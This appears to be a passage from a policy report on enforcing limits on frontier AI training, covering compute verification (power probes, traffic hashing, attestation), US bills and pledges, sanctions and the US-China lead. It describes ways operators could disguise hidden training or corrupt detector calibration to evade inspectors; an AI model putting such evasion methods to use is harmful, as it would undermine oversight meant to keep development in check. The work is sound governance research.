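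Suppose that a group writes 100,000 tokens a second. Chat services typically wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, according to Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, so the group needs to send 20 megabytes a second. The gradients of a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, come to 200 gigabytes. Sending them once over the same link would take

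200 × 10^9 bytes ÷ (20 × 10^6 bytes per second) = 10,000 seconds ≈ 2.8 hours.

A large training run normally makes such an exchange every second or every few seconds, so the groups could not train efficiently together, though they could still train separately. At the 10^15 operations a second per chip that Scher and colleagues assume for a skilled violator, 128 H100s would take about 90 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and 25 years to reach 10^26. Slow links would therefore greatly help enforce a ceiling of 10^26, but a halt at 10^24 would need smaller groups or another check on what happens inside them.

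Scher and Thiergart think engineers could make the change with slightly modified existing equipment, and that inspectors would need physical access but not access to code. They report no test of the design. Its main weakness is that researchers are finding ways to train with less communication between sites. As those methods improve, a given limit on the links provides less assurance, and tightening the limit eventually interferes with serving customers.

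### Recomputing a sample of the traffic

Inspectors could also record the data entering and leaving a data centre and later check whether the declared work accounts for it. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway that would sit on every cable to the outside world. It computes a hash of each message, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the message. The inspector keeps the hashes and the operator stores the messages. Months later, the inspector picks hashes at random and demands the corresponding messages. A secure facility then runs the declared model on the recorded inputs and compares the results with the recorded outputs.

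If the operator has misreported a fraction f of the records, k random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k.

With 3,200 checks, the inspector has a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand, however much traffic there is. If only one record in 100,000 is false, the same sample misses it 97 per cent of the time.

The method shows that the outputs came from declared work. A hidden training run could still take place inside the building, but the resulting model would be hard to send out over the monitored cables. Inspectors would also have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a drive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes taps on the links between chips, which could expose the hidden run directly. The strongest versions of these taps would need redesigned hardware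 around the chips.

The gateway protects secrets well, because the inspector sees only hashes, and a passive splitter in the optical cable lets the operator confirm that nothing else is going out. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the gateway, but they expect a small team of engineers could produce a demonstration device in a few months. The recomputation facility may be harder, since both sides must trust it with company secrets. AI chips also do not always give the same output for the same input, so a small mismatch may not be a sign of cheating. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) is about removing that variation.

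### Telling training from inference

During training, a chip works backwards through a model's calculations and updates the model's weights. Inference involves neither step, and researchers have tried several ways to detect the difference.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the sensors built into Nvidia chips. They took nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Over five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training and then taught their classifier to recognise them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and found that the update step stood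 out most clearly.

Both classifiers learned from examples of training workloads. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe on an H200 but trained the detector only on the declared workload, so that it would flag anything else. An inspector using this approach does not have to anticipate every way of disguising undeclared work.

A single meter for a whole building would be much easier to install. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and then exchange data in sync, about once a second, so the building's power draw has a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. They tested it on simulated data because measurements from real facilities are proprietary.

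| Test | Undisguised training | False alarms | Most difficult disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari: built-in sensors | Detected in 98.9% of readings | 3.1% of readings | 43 to 87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp: probe on one chip | 97% of all recordings sorted correctly | Included in the 97% | 48 to 88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson: probe on one chip, declared work only | Detected in at least 99.9% of readings | 0.6% when generating text, 0.1% when idle | At least 99.9% detected |
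| Kimpson and colleagues: building meter, simulated | Detected in at least 96% of readings | 1% of readings | 27% of five-minute readings, but 87% of runs within a day |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because each test used different disguises. Kimpson's did not include the disguise that had worked best against the earlier classifiers. The disguises also slowed training, by 28 to 69 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. In small-scale training runs, the only disguise that often evaded the building meter needed at least 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result. A company that used such disguises to evade a speed limit would therefore still be partly slowed.

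If an inspector treated each of Rahman and Tajdari's 30-second readings separately, a 3.1 per cent error rate would produce about 90 false alarms per chip per day. A usable monitor would therefore have to combine readings over time and across chips. The operator's own software also reads the built-in sensors and could report invented values, so Rahman and Tajdari assume tamper-resistant hardware that signs the readings. An external probe avoids this problem, but someone has to fit one to every server and guard it.

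The largest machines in any of these physical tests had eight AI chips. Rahman and Tajdari detected training spread over several chips at least 99.6 per cent of the time, but nobody in these studies tried to detect training divided among several data centres. An inspector who clears each site separately may miss a run that spans them, so inspectors would need to combine evidence from all the sites to be confident in the overall result.

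Inspectors could also correctly identify a workload as inference but miss that it contributes to training, because reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation both involve a great deal of inference. They would also need to know where the outputs went, since a company could train its next model on them elsewhere.

### Measuring how much computation ran

To enforce a FLOP ceiling, an inspector needs to know how many operations the chips performed. Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies with the precision of the arithmetic and other things the operator controls, so an electricity meter can't give an exact count. Suppose the declared work could legitimately use 100 kilowatt-hours, but the operator can do it with 70. If the meter reads 100, the inspector can't tell whether the declared work was done inefficiently or the other 30 went to hidden work.

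In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work an inspector could miss. With power readings alone, the inspector could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use faster, less precise arithmetic than the declared work. This is a worst-case bound, but they constructed a schedule that could hide at least 41 per cent. The bound fell to 5.9 per cent when the inspector could re-run the declared work under the same conditions and the tightest further restrictions they considered were in place.

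At top speed, 30,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. If the same percentages applied to these chips, 3 × 10^26 operations could go undetected with power readings alone, three times a ceiling of 10^26. With re-running, the figure would be 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector could probably accept that under the ceiling, but it is fifteen times the limit under a halt set at 10^24.

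Scher and Thiergart call the general approach compute accounting. The operator records what each chip did, inspectors verify as much of the record as they can, and the operator must show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. No single verification method has to be perfect, because each one reduces the number of unverified chip-hours.

### A data centre declared inference-only

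Suppose a halt at 10^24 FLOP is in force and a company declares that its data centre of 10,000 H200s is used only for inference. This example scales up Kimpson's experiment, which used one chip and one small model, so it describes how monitoring might work rather than a system that anyone has run.

At installation, inspectors check the serial numbers, slow the links between groups of chips, clamp probes to the power cables and seal them. The company controls the software but cannot touch the probes. It lists everything the chips will do: processing prompts and generating answers for each model, and sitting idle.

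Inspectors then record the current during each kind of declared work. They use one set of recordings to define normal work for the detector and another to set its alarm threshold. This is the easiest stage to corrupt. When Kimpson mixed about 5 per cent training into the second set, the detector missed all of the best-hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors therefore have to control the chips during recording. They also need to record several sessions, because a detector using references from one day wrongly flagged 29 per cent of ordinary text generation on other days.

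Before relying on the monitor, inspectors run some training themselves to check whether the monitor flags it. One of Kimpson's faulty detectors flagged only 0.17 per cent of openly conducted training, so a single trial would have revealed the fault. Another detected open training but missed hidden training, so the trial must also include training that resembles the declared work.

Kimpson's detector examined overlapping five-second stretches of current and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive stretches looked wrong. It caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitoring 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but a full-sized system would clearly need a much lower one.

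Suppose the probes on 500 chips raise an alarm for six hours one night, and the company explains that it started serving a new model and forgot to declare it. The alarm can't confirm this, because it shows only that the work was undeclared. In Kimpson's tests, non-AI work scored as high as training did. The inspectors ask for the job records, have the company run the new model on a sample of that night's requests, and compare the current the chips draw with the disputed recording. If the two match, the explanation is plausible and the inspectors add the model to the reference.

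If the company has lost the records, the inspectors can still calculate the most that the chips could have done:

500 chips × 21,600 seconds × 10^15 per second ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

That is about 1 per cent of the limit, so it would take about ninety nights of unexplained use to train a forbidden model. An agreement should therefore specify how many unexplained chip-hours a site may accumulate before they count as a breach. Otherwise, each dispute will turn into an argument about intentions.

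### Signed records, meters and licences

Evidence could also come from the chip through attestation, which can cover the software a chip has loaded as well as the chip itself. Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human extends the idea to a signed record of the code, data and computation used in a training run. The record need not reveal the code or data. Eventually, each model output would carry a certified total of the FLOP that went into it, which would be the most direct evidence available for checking compliance with a FLOP ceiling.

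Such a record is only as reliable as the chip. Baker and colleagues think security features inside chips could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error. But the supplier might be untrustworthy, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. Nvidia chips already offer Confidential Computing, which runs approved code in a protected area that outsiders cannot read. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government.

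They also describe a secure processor that could be fitted beside the AI chip in older hardware. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job, and its enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024 they estimated that one version would take less than two years to design and test. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that both the on-chip and the external methods could still be evaded until engineers made substantial progress.

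The renewable licences in the Compute Pause Button proposal rely on chips that meter their own operations. Keep the Future Human points out that phones already accept only approved software and that manufacturers already lock and unlock features remotely. It also suggests that each chip carry a list of the other chips it may connect to, which would limit cluster size without requiring special cabling. Since a meter cannot distinguish training from inference, the regulator would still need to use one of the other methods before renewing a licence.

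If a law bans new models from research for 90 days, a signed record of which model ran on the research chips provides much of the evidence needed to check compliance. But the record doesn't show whether a permitted model was used to improve a product or to design its successor. To check restrictions on how models are used, Scher suggests software that scans prompts and outputs for forbidden research, as companies already do for other misuse. Adding forbidden research to these scans would be fairly easy, but it would be hard to prove to an outsider that the software saw everything. This would also be the most intrusive method discussed here, because the software reads what users write.

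### Auditors at home and inspectors abroad

Within one country, much of this equipment may be unnecessary. An embedded evaluator can check the chip inventory, job records and customers' invoices against one another and against what the staff say. The AI Futures Project thinks protected whistleblowers and interviews might be enough to enforce an allocation rule if the penalties were harsh, though it would prefer auditors with extensive access.

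Auditors would have to account for nearly all of the computation. A company with 500,000 H100s has 12 million chip-hours a day. If 2 per cent are unexplained, those 240,000 chip-hours could supply 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day at a normal training speed, or about 10^25 in a month. An error of that size hardly matters to a rule that reserves 70 per cent of computation for customers, but the monthly total is ten times the limit in a halt at 10^24 FLOP.

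These methods work domestically because the government enforces the rule against companies rather than against itself. An employee who reports a company can turn to the courts, but one who reports a secret state project may go to prison. A government that breaks the rule can also forge invoices, instruct staff and keep inspectors out of a building. Baker and colleagues still include whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence among their six layers of verification. They think states could use these three soonest, but consider the effectiveness of each uncertain.

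Rival states would want evidence that did not depend on the honesty of the state hosting the chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's plan for a US-China agreement would put all chips in secure data centres that both countries could audit. To recompute samples, the two countries would also need a site that neither could secretly control. Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers to oversee thousands of chips running for several months, which fits a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP. A few hundred chips could break a halt at 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors enforcing the halt would have to apply the methods to much smaller clusters.

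### Privacy, security flaws and remote control

Companies may worry about their trade secrets, and customers about the privacy of their conversations. Supporters reply that power sensors record no text and that hashes reveal almost nothing, but Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which attackers used broadly similar measurements to recover a model's design and even users' text. Their own classifier worked nearly as well when they reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, so inspectors could partly address this risk by using slower probes, which should reveal less. The raw recordings could also stay on site in a sealed box that reports only alarms.

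Another objection is that the verification hardware might itself be faulty or sabotaged. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which concluded that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. Owners cannot repair such a flaw with a software update. Baker and colleagues would use several methods, so that a violator would have to defeat them all. This helps only if the methods can fail independently. Signed records and built-in sensors both depend on the same chip, so combining either with a current probe gives more assurance than combining them with each other.

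Remote control is a more serious worry because whoever issues licences could shut down a company they disliked or a foreign country's hospitals. *Keep the Future Human* replies that oversight would affect only a few large companies, could be limited to readings without access to models or data, and could use software that anyone may inspect. Those safeguards address surveillance but not the power to switch chips off. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

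If every party to an agreement must approve the renewal of chip licences, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing. It would be safer for licences to renew automatically unless several parties voted to stop them, although a government could then shield its own violators by voting against a shutdown. Power probes and network taps can't shut chips down, so governments that fear misuse of remote shutdown could begin with those tools and leave it out.

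## Enforcing the rule against violators and countries outside it

The authority to fine a violator or switch off its chips depends on whether the rule is a company's voluntary pledge, a law binding companies in a government's territory, or an agreement between governments. Pledges take effect soonest but carry the weakest penalties.

| Source of the rule | Whom it binds | How soon it can start | Penalty for a breach |
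|---|---|---|---|
| One company's pledge | That company, until it changes its mind | The same day | Embarrassment, and perhaps lost staff and customers |
| A pact between companies | Those that sign | Weeks or months, if antitrust law allows it | Usually none |
| National law | Every company in the country | Months to years | Fines, closure, prison |
| International agreement | Governments that join, and companies through them | Probably years | Sanctions, loss of chip supplies, disruption of the project |

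### Pledges and the White House accord

Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait on its own and can drop it without anyone's permission. Rodriguez points out that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has let the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. OpenAI is honest about commercial pressure in this clause, but the pledge may lapse when a rival is racing ahead, which is when a slowdown would be most useful.

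The most prominent joint pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI in general. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promises four layers of oversight:

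- controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure managers fix any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign it.

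The companies agreed on dates with the administration on 3 December. By the end of the year, each is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to hold a first board review by then, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord also does not name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so the six audits may be hard to compare.

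The accord sets no limit on computation, capability or pace. It may still help enforce a later speed limit, because a law could set a ceiling for the new auditors to check. The signers allowed for legislation, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, announced on 9 November, is also voluntary. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

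### Why companies hesitate to agree a limit

Companies do not agree to slow down together in either document. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output is one of the clearest violations. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to train no model above 10^26 FLOP, a court might see this as three competitors keeping better products off the market.

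A concern for safety may not excuse companies that agree among themselves to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court held that an industry that thinks competition harms the public should ask Congress for an exemption.

The legal risk depends on what companies agree to do. Agreeing on a common method of testing models restrains competition much less than agreeing on a common ceiling, and a company that slows down by itself has made no agreement. A public offer to wait 90 days if rivals do the same falls somewhere between acting alone and making an agreement. Lawyers might reasonably advise against such an offer even if every company wanted to wait.

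Congress could grant an exemption, but Republican Senator Josh Hawley has already answered that idea with "no, no, no", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Hawley would make companies pay for the harm their agents do and does not want them colluding or writing their own rules. He has a point, since the leading companies might choose a ceiling that suits them better than it suits newcomers or the public. Companies would not need to agree on a limit if a government set it. OpenAI's November proposal relied on agreement among laboratories, but the company also argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic governments must determine the rules, not companies acting alone.

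### Bills before Congress

The bill closest to a moratorium is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The House version, as described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, would cover any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold officials would adjust each year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or release one that was not already public, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. GPT-4, trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, would be covered, so companies could keep running it but not modify it.

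The pause would end when the department is ready, regardless of whether the models are safe. A president could therefore prolong it by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by hiring quickly and issuing weak rules. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent.

Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders' office compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and says companies would face a "corporate death penalty". This means they could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Both versions of the bill are still in committee.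 TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January.

In March, Sanders had already proposed a halt to building and upgrading large AI data centres until Congress passed laws on safety review and other matters. His bill would also restrict exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill would limit the growth of computation, but companies could keep training with the chips they had.

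The bipartisan Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, sets no compute ceiling. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials could use this power without first setting a FLOP limit, but they would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent. That may be too late for a rule meant to prevent dangerous models from being built.

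In September, Senate leaders of both parties discussed a third approach, which would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. Negotiators also considered giving federal courts a role when the government wanted to block a release, and stopping states from enforcing some of their own AI laws (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

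Trump considers existing legal powers adequate, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release. Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. If Trump changed his mind, the government could move much faster, though the AI Futures Project thinks some measures might need Congress. The group suggests that the government could control the supply of computation through the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

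### From fines to sanctions

A regulator needs penalties of varying severity, because one severe enough to stop a determined violator would be excessive for a late report. The mildest is a fine, which deters a company that expects to lose more from being caught than it gains from the breach. If a forbidden training run is worth $10 billion and the chance of being caught is one half, the fine must exceed $20 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is one twenty-thousandth of that. Even a fine of the right size may fail if managers believe the first company to build superintelligence wins everything.

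Suspending a company's permission to train directly removes the gain from breaking the rule. The company's existing models can keep running, so customers who had no part in the breach are not harmed. Closing the whole company is a harsher threat but a less believable one, since officials would hesitate to cut off hospitals and banks that use its models. A prison sentence punishes the manager who ordered the training run, and the company cannot take on that penalty for them.

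Governments could next tell chipmakers and cloud companies to stop supplying the violator. Cutting off supply takes time to work unless the chips need renewable licences. If a fifth of the violator's chips fail each year and it can't buy more, it will still have about half of them after three years.

The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues provides for three measures against countries: export controls on chips and chipmaking supplies, economic sanctions, and visa bans. Countries that joined could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure. A small country that imports all its chips would have strong reasons to comply. The United States and China are harder cases because each would have a veto on the agreement's executive council, so neither would have reason to expect punishment from it. If one of them cheated, the other would have to retaliate alone, withdraw or tolerate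 the cheating.

### Disrupting a forbidden project

The last step in the draft is to "disrupt ASI development if needed" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). This might mean a cyberattack on a data centre, sabotage or, at the extreme, an air strike. Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by the United States and China could suppress other countries' projects enough to remove the threat.

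Whether such a threat deters depends on how likely the violator thinks it is to be stopped in time. Suppose it gains G if it finishes the project and loses L if the coalition stops it, and the chance of being stopped is p. Cheating does not pay when

p × L > (1 − p) × G.

If a violator's leaders value success as much as they fear disruption, a chance of detection just above 50 per cent is enough to deter them. If they value success ten times as much, the chance must exceed about 91 per cent. No inspector could guarantee that for a hidden cluster of 300 chips. The threat of disruption is more convincing against a project with tens of thousands of chips, which intelligence agencies have a good chance of finding.

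Disruption may also achieve less than it seems to. A developer can keep copies of a half-trained model elsewhere and resume on other chips. Israel bombed and destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq then put far more effort into a secret weapons programme.

The United States and China together would probably never have to carry out a threat to attack data centres in a small country without nuclear weapons. The same threat between the two of them is much more dangerous, because an attack on data centres in either country could start a war between nuclear powers. Fear of an attack could also lead a government to scatter and hide its chips. That would make inspection harder, which would make its rival more suspicious.

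Mistakes would add to the danger. Because the draft presumes the worst of any unauthorised run above the limit, an accounting error could look like the start of an emergency. If inspectors had a 5 per cent chance each year of seriously but wrongly accusing an honest country, the chance of at least one such accusation in ten years would be

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 per cent,

and the authors expect that the halt might last decades. An agreement that permits disruption should therefore require several steps first, such as an inspection at short notice and a temporary shutdown of the disputed site.

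Some channels for this already exist. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The Washington think tank IFP recommends using the two countries' AI dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them.

The AI Futures Project would instead use the threat to deal with the compute overhang that a long agreement would build up in both countries. It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", so that neither side could count on using its spare chips to race ahead if the agreement collapsed. Such a threat is less likely to cause a war if both governments accept it in advance and it applies only to chips in declared data centres. The arrangement would still depend on each government being confident that the other had no large hidden stock of chips.

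### Whether China would overtake a restrained United States

No agreement with China limits AI training today, so an American rule would restrain only one of the two leading countries. Trump thinks this would be disastrous. "You're going to have a winner and a loser," he said at the signing of the accord, adding that there would probably be no second place. He has called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax" and said that strong regulation would bankrupt AI companies. Amodei opposes a halt partly because he too worries about losing to China, but he maintains that American companies could slow down together without giving up the country's lead. How far each is right depends on the size of that lead and how much a restriction would reduce it.

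In a December 2026 analysis, ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. The six-to-seven-month estimate is based on Epoch AI's comparison of models by public release date. ChinaTalk suspects that the true gap is about two months longer, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

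ChinaTalk calls the advantage of following a leader "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. A Chinese company can distil American models by training its own models on their answers. It can also wait to buy the datasets and practice environments for which American companies paid a premium until they become cheap. It can also learn from published research, gossip and spying.

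The larger figure is close to an IFP estimate based on chips. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Given how capability has grown with computing power, this should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that the Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation.

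### What a cut in computation would cost

Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling has the same value it is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. The cost of a cut is then

months lost = 3.25 × log2(old computation ÷ new computation).

Halving American research computation means a loss of 3.25 months. Cutting it to a tenth, which is 3.32 halvings, means a loss of about 11 months. These losses are slightly larger than the ones implied earlier by the growth rates of training runs and algorithms.

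The next table shows the 13-month lead minus the losses. The third column assumes that drafting still recovers half of the lead, whatever its size, and the last column assumes that it always recovers 6.5 months.

| American research computation | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting is worth 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
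| A half | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |
| A tenth | 2.2 months | 1.1 months | China leads by 4.3 months |

The third column is more plausible for large cuts, because a company gains less from copying a rival as it catches up, and nothing from a rival it has passed. But a cut to a tenth would still leave hardly any margin, and the AI Futures Project's allocation rule comes close to a cut of that size. In Dean and Larsen's example, the rule would reduce the computation for improving models from 66 to 10 per cent of the total, which would lose 8.8 months and leave a lead of two months after drafting. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions would use up a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it, which is fair for a halving but optimistic for the allocation rule.

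These figures assume that the ratio of 16, which describes all AI computation, also holds for research. If American companies use a larger share of their computation to serve customers than Chinese companies do, their research advantage is smaller. The figures also assume that China neither slows down in response nor builds data centres faster.

A fixed cap would also reduce the United States' lead more over time than a percentage limit would. Under a fixed cap, the United States loses another 3.25 months of its lead each time Chinese computation doubles, and four doublings eliminate the original lead. A country that imposed a fixed cap alone would therefore need to raise it regularly or reach an early agreement with China.

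The value of a doubling is based on years in which people did most of the research, and it could change if AI takes over that work. Rodriguez writes that if one company paused for a month while AI did all of a rival's research, the rival might make several months' progress in that time. The same could happen between countries, although Chinese companies would have far fewer chips on which to run AI researchers.

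### If the United States stopped completely

The formula cannot describe a halt because it would give an infinite loss. The AI Futures Project estimates the current US lead at four to eight months. It thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because so much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. In 2025, Scher and colleagues put the time at around six months. They conclude that any halt must be global, and that even if the United States and China halted together, someone else would catch up in only a couple of years.

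The AI Futures Project is more hopeful. It thinks a year, used well, would reduce the risk substantially, and that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. To do so, officials would need to know what Chinese companies had built but not released, and to act early, because a frontier training run takes months. A halt planned to last the full year would leave no time for such a run.

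China might also choose to follow an American limit, either for its own safety or to secure an agreement. If it did not, the United States would at least have learned how to run such a rule. Trump argues as if the United States could never recover any lead it lost, which leaves little room for either possibility. His argument would be more persuasive if a lead of a few months reliably decided the outcome and the leader could keep its models to itself.

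### Export controls, distillation and theft

Export controls raise the ratio of American to Chinese computation by reducing China's. Each time they halve Chinese computation, the American lead grows by 3.25 months, enough to offset a halving of American computation. IFP's ratio includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If the Commerce Department's new limits on such rentals removed a quarter of Chinese computation, the lead would grow by about six weeks.

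Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on Anthropic's behalf, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic says export controls have helped preserve democracies' lead in computation. The company would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese rivals, but IFP's calculation supports its view of chips. Congress is considering tighter controls in the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bipartisan bill that went to a Senate committee in April (LegiScan, 2026).

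The chip controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. Amodei wants to negotiate with China on safety while keeping the controls in place, which lends some support to the *Global Times* complaint about his plan. Negotiators could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but the extra chips would increase China's computing power, and the inspections would have to be good enough to justify that.

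Stopping distillation would help even more than the rental limits. If drafting recovers half of a 13-month lead, ending drafting would double the lead from 6.5 months to 13, and American companies could then cut their research computation to a quarter of its current level and be no worse off than now. Stopping distillation alone would bring most, but not all, of that benefit. ChinaTalk describes one distillation campaign in which Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models.

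Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect distillers, customers who harvest answers to train other models. Anthropic reports early evidence that the data distillers collect has fallen by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI's testers once recovered hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now do so in under 1 per cent. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round these defences. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

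The defences are weakest for programming. When a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can see each action even if the reasoning is hidden, and can run the code to check whether it works. ChinaTalk thinks programming is where Chinese companies have copied most and come closest to the American ones. It is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

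A government could reduce drafting by requiring companies to wait longer before releasing new models. If American companies waited an extra six months, Chinese companies would get new models to learn from about six months later, and the gap between the best public American and Chinese models might hardly change. The delay would not slow development inside the American companies, but a regulator could combine it with a limit that did.

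Theft could make these calculations irrelevant, since a thief who steals a model immediately catches up with its owner. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against a foreign government, and argues that slowing down while improving security might leave the United States further ahead. If the lead at full speed is 6.5 months, with a 50 per cent chance that China erases it by stealing the best model, the expected lead is 3.25 months. If halving research computation reduces the lead to 4.9 months but better security cuts the chance of theft to 10 per cent, the expected lead is 4.4 months. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the benefit depends on companies spending the extra time on security. Anthropic gave security and alignment as its two reasons for delaying its next pretraining run, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts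 and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

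## Choosing between a speed limit and a moratorium

With a lead of only a few months, the United States could stop briefly or go slowly for longer before China caught up. An agreement with China would offer the same choice over a period of years. The table compares speed limits and moratoria on six points a government would have to weigh.

| | Speed limit | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Delay gained | Part of the time it lasts. Under a fixed compute ceiling, a year's progress takes about 21 months | All the time it lasts, less any progress in secret or abroad |
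| Capability level at which the time falls | Spread over the levels that models pass through | The level models have reached when the halt begins |
| Ease of checking | Legal and illegal runs look alike, but only large violations matter much | The line is clear, but a few hundred hidden chips can cross it |
| Harm from one undetected breach | Usually small, because honest companies are advancing too | Possibly large, because the violator may be the only one advancing |
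| Cost to companies and users | New models arrive later | No new frontier models, though existing ones keep running |
| Difficulty of ending it | Officials can raise the ceiling in steps | Someone must declare further training safe, and unused chips and methods allow a sudden jump |

These are typical cases, and the details of a rule can change them. For example, a limit on AI research is harder to check than a compute ceiling, and a halt is easier to check if companies must use all their chips to serve customers.

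### The case for stopping

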